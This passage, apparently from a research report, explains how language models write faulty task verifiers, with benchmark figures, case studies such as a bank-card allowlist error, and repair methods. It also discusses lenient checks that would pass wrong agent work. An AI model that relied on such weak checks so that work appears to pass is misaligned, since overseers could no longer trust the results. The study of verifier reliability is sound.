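| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting wrong solutions (79% to 96% rejected) than at accepting correct ones (21% to 70% accepted). Newer models have since superseded GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 and may do better.

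The type of task made a large difference. Averaged over the models, the verifiers accepted 79% of correct solutions to function-calling tasks, 40% to software tasks and only 28% to state tasks. No model's verifiers accepted even half of the correct solutions to state tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks on state tasks, but they also accepted only 23% of the correct solutions.

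The agent program a model ran in also affected its score. All 19 models ran in the same program, Pi. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in Pi and 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the best result of any combination of model and program. Four OpenAI models scored 4 to 27 points lower in OpenAI's Codex than in Pi.

### Verifiers that reject everything

The low acceptance rates come mainly from a minority of verifiers that reject every solution, right or wrong, rather than from most verifiers being slightly too strict. In the records of nine models, these verifiers produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections.

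Yin and colleagues examined a separate batch of 222 verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra in more detail. Of these, 123 accepted every correct solution to their task, 23 accepted some and 76 accepted none. Seventy-five of the 76 rejected every solution, correct or wrong, and produced 551 of the batch's 587 false rejections.

The 75 verifiers that reject everything also make the others look worse at accepting correct work and better at rejecting wrong work than they are. All 222 verifiers together accepted 64% of correct solutions and rejected 95% of wrong ones. The other 147 alone accepted about 97% of correct solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones, so if anything they were slightly too lenient.

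This pattern arises because a solution has to meet all of a verifier's conditions to pass. If a verifier has nine sensible conditions and a tenth that no correct solution meets, it rejects every correct solution. It rejects the wrong solutions too, so it appears excellent at catching errors.

A verifier like this makes its task useless for training, because every attempt scores zero. Testing it on one known correct solution would reveal the fault before training, but a developer who needs generated verifiers may not have such a solution.

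### A bank-card task and a missing query

One of GPT-6 Astra's failures comes from τ²-bench. An agent at a bank has to submit the card application a customer requests and record the reason for closing a card. The agent may also look up the customer's past disputes with a read-only query from the public list of tools.

GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a verifier with an allowlist, meaning a list of the only tools an agent may use. The purpose was reasonable, since the verifier should fail an agent that makes unrelated changes to the customer's records. But the model left the dispute query off the list. The verifier then handled a correct run as follows:

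1. The agent looks up the disputes, submits the right application and records the reason.
2. The verifier compares the agent's tools with the allowlist and does not find the dispute query.
3. It rejects the run for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation", although the query changed nothing.
4. It stops there, without replaying the run or looking at the resulting database.

All nine correct runs included the query, so all nine failed. Comparing the database before and after the run would have caught unrelated changes without any list of tools.

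A verifier for a shop task had a similar error in its word list. The order in the task had three office items: a keyboard, headphones and a chair. The model's list of office words included "headset" but not "headphones", so the verifier counted two items and rejected all nine correct solutions.

### Why the models' own tests missed the errors

Before submitting a verifier, a model could test it on solutions the model had written. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers for 12 tasks to learn why this testing had not helped. They chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases do not show how common each cause is.

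For eight of the 16, including the bank-card verifier, the model never saw its verifier accept a complete correct solution. In the bank-card case, the model wrote a test run that was meant to pass, but it had used up its 20 permitted executions in the environment, and the test failed. The model wrote in its final message that testing was incomplete, but submitted the verifier anyway. The test run also left out the dispute query, so it wouldn't have revealed the fault even if it had passed.

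In the other eight, the tests worked but were based on the same mistaken assumption as the verifier. One verifier for a software repair task rejected any change to an `__init__.py` file, although the task allowed such changes. The model's own correct solution passed because it edited a different file, but all four hidden correct solutions edited an `__init__.py` file and failed.

The same thing could easily happen with the ten invoices. A model that treats sorting by supplier as a requirement will write a verifier that checks for it and a test workbook sorted that way. Fifty more workbooks in the same order would all pass without revealing the mistake. Wrong workbooks wouldn't reveal it either, because even a verifier that rejects everything classifies them correctly. The tests need to include a valid variant, such as a correct workbook sorted by date.

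Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort in Pi from low to high improved its overall score by only 0.5 points, while the number of tasks on which it ran out of executions rose from 4 to 77 of 127. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some executions for testing the final verifier and tracing each of its conditions to the task's requirements, but they have not tested whether these steps help.

### Veritas as a generator

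*Veritas*, whose audit found that official verifiers are more often too lenient, also presents a system for writing new ones. The system adds three sets of instructions to OpenCode, an existing coding agent.

The evidence header lists what the verifier can see when it judges a solution, such as the conversation and the database before and after the run. Under the header's rules, the verifier can't use the conversation to overrule the database on a question the database can settle. In the banking task where *Veritas* had removed the record of an identity check, plain OpenCode's verifier passed the run because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The verifier written with the header checked for the database record and failed the run. The model must also leave a requirement unchecked if the evidence can't show whether the agent met it.

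The rule library has 19,603 entries, mostly on finance and law, covering requirements that tasks leave unstated. In one airline task, a silver member books a basic-economy ticket and wants all her free baggage. She is entitled to one bag, but the model writing the verifier cannot see the airline's policy. Plain Claude Code looked at existing basic-economy bookings and found no bags, so its verifier required zero. With the library, it found that silver members get two bags in ordinary economy and correctly guessed one for basic economy. However, that rule came from another task in the same benchmark, and most real tasks would not have such a close match.

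The nine writing principles for the model include using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong and always delivering a working file.

The researchers measured agreement with official verdicts by kappa, counting a missing verdict as wrong. On 58 τ²-bench tasks, *Veritas* scored 0.79, against 0.73 for Claude Code, the best of seven alternatives. All the systems used the same model, GLM-5.2. The lead is doubtful because two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.08 and the researchers had used these tasks while designing *Veritas*. On two command-line benchmarks not used in the design, *Veritas* led by 0.07 to 0.08.

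The writing principles mattered most. Without them, agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25 because the model wrote more checks and its verifiers rejected more correct solutions. OpenCode with no additions reached 0.56, so giving a model more information about a task can make its verifier worse.

Even with all three additions, the verifiers accepted only 15 of the 33 reference solutions on Terminal-Bench (45%). They rejected 97% of the no-ops. Missing verdicts explain little of the low acceptance rate, since only 7 of 189 solutions lacked one.

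Avoiding false rejections can also produce weak checks. One Terminal-Bench task asks for particular positions in six protein sequences, and all the correct positions hold the amino acid cysteine. Two systems guessed the answer, required an exact match to it and rejected the reference solution. The *Veritas* verifiers instead checked only the format and whether each listed position held a cysteine. They judged all seven test solutions correctly, but they would also pass an agent that listed the wrong cysteines.

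### Repairing a verifier from its disagreements

A developer without a reference solution can still compare a verifier with a second opinion. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, describe a system in which agents write verifiers for 33 desktop applications, including office programs, and then repair them in four steps:

1. A strong agent attempts an easy task, and the system saves the final state of the computer.
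2. A model evaluator judges each requirement from the agent's actions and screenshots, while the verifier judges the same requirements by reading files and application data.
3. The system compares the two sets of verdicts and decides whether each disagreement comes from the agent's failure or a fault in the verifier.
4. If the verifier is at fault, the system edits its code and runs it again on the saved state, up to three times.

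In one case, an agent tagged and rated three photographs in the program darktable. The evaluator passed all ten requirements, but the verifier failed the four about tags. It searched for them in the wrong database file and counted the resulting error as missing tags. The repaired verifier passed all ten requirements. Terminal-Bench's grading code made the opposite mistake when it counted a skipped test as a pass.

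The researchers tried the method on 450 easy tasks. The verifier and the evaluator disagreed on 159, and the verifier was wrong on 76 of these (17% of all the tasks), even though the verifiers had already passed their own tests. The system repaired 68 of the 76. On a separate set of 120 tasks with human verdicts, the verifiers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

The evaluator agreed with people on 95 of the 120 tasks (79%), so it seems to have been less accurate than the verifiers it helped to repair. It can still be useful because it makes different mistakes, so its disagreements with a verifier point to possible errors. But it can't reveal an error that it shares with the verifier, and its own errors could make a sound verifier worse. In one spreadsheet task, an agent typed "alpha beta" into one cell instead of splitting the words across two, which looks almost right in a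 screenshot. If the system treated this rejection as a verifier error, it would loosen a correct check. Wei and colleagues do not report how often the system attributed a disagreement to the wrong side.

### How far this applies to documents and spreadsheets

State tasks are the part of VerifierBench closest to office work, and models did worst on them. Some of the difficulty is specific to those tasks, because the verifier often has to replay an agent's actions to determine the result, whereas it can just open a workbook or memo. But a file can store the same correct result in many more ways, and a verifier might wrongly reject any of them. Models writing office verifiers could therefore do better or worse than the 28% acceptance rate on state tasks.

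Whether the developer has a reference solution probably matters more than the type of file. Testing verifiers on the reference solution removes those that reject everything, but it does not find missing checks like the ones that let corrupted numbers through in Scale AI's test. The *Veritas* rule library would not help with these in most file tasks, because the system uses it only when the verifier can see the agent's conversation or actions.

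*OpenComputer* includes a workbook task with model-written checks. An agent has to calculate commission on 20 sales records, using a nested IF formula that sets the rate at 10% for sales above 20,000, 8% for other sales of at least 10,000 and 5% for the rest. The published checks test the first row's formulas and the values in a low, a middle and a high example. An agent that wrote "at least 20,000" instead of "above 20,000" would pass these checks unless one of the examples was exactly 20,000. The checks also require the commission formula to refer to the cell with the rate, so they would reject a correct formula that calculated the rate and commission together. The paper presents these checks as a sample, and others may cover some of the gaps.

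In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, experts write the scoring criteria, and a coding agent turns them into a verifier and looks for mismatches. The experts then inspect the code item by item for both kinds of error. An expert reading the code would probably notice a wrong threshold, but it is harder to notice that a condition excludes a valid formula nobody has thought of.

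The hardest tier of OfficeEditBench shows why it is not enough for a verifier to accept the reference output. Its verifiers accepted all 50 reference outputs and rejected all 50 unchanged inputs and 12 deliberately faulty variants. But they also rejected all 145 sets of files that three agents delivered. A check that the rest of the Word document was unchanged failed in 128 of them, including all 49 from Codex. The agents did make real mistakes. Wu and Wu report that neither Codex nor Doubao met all the content requirements in any of these tasks. However, the check could also be rejecting a harmless difference in how Codex saves documents. One could test this by making the correct edits by hand in Word and running the verifier on the result.
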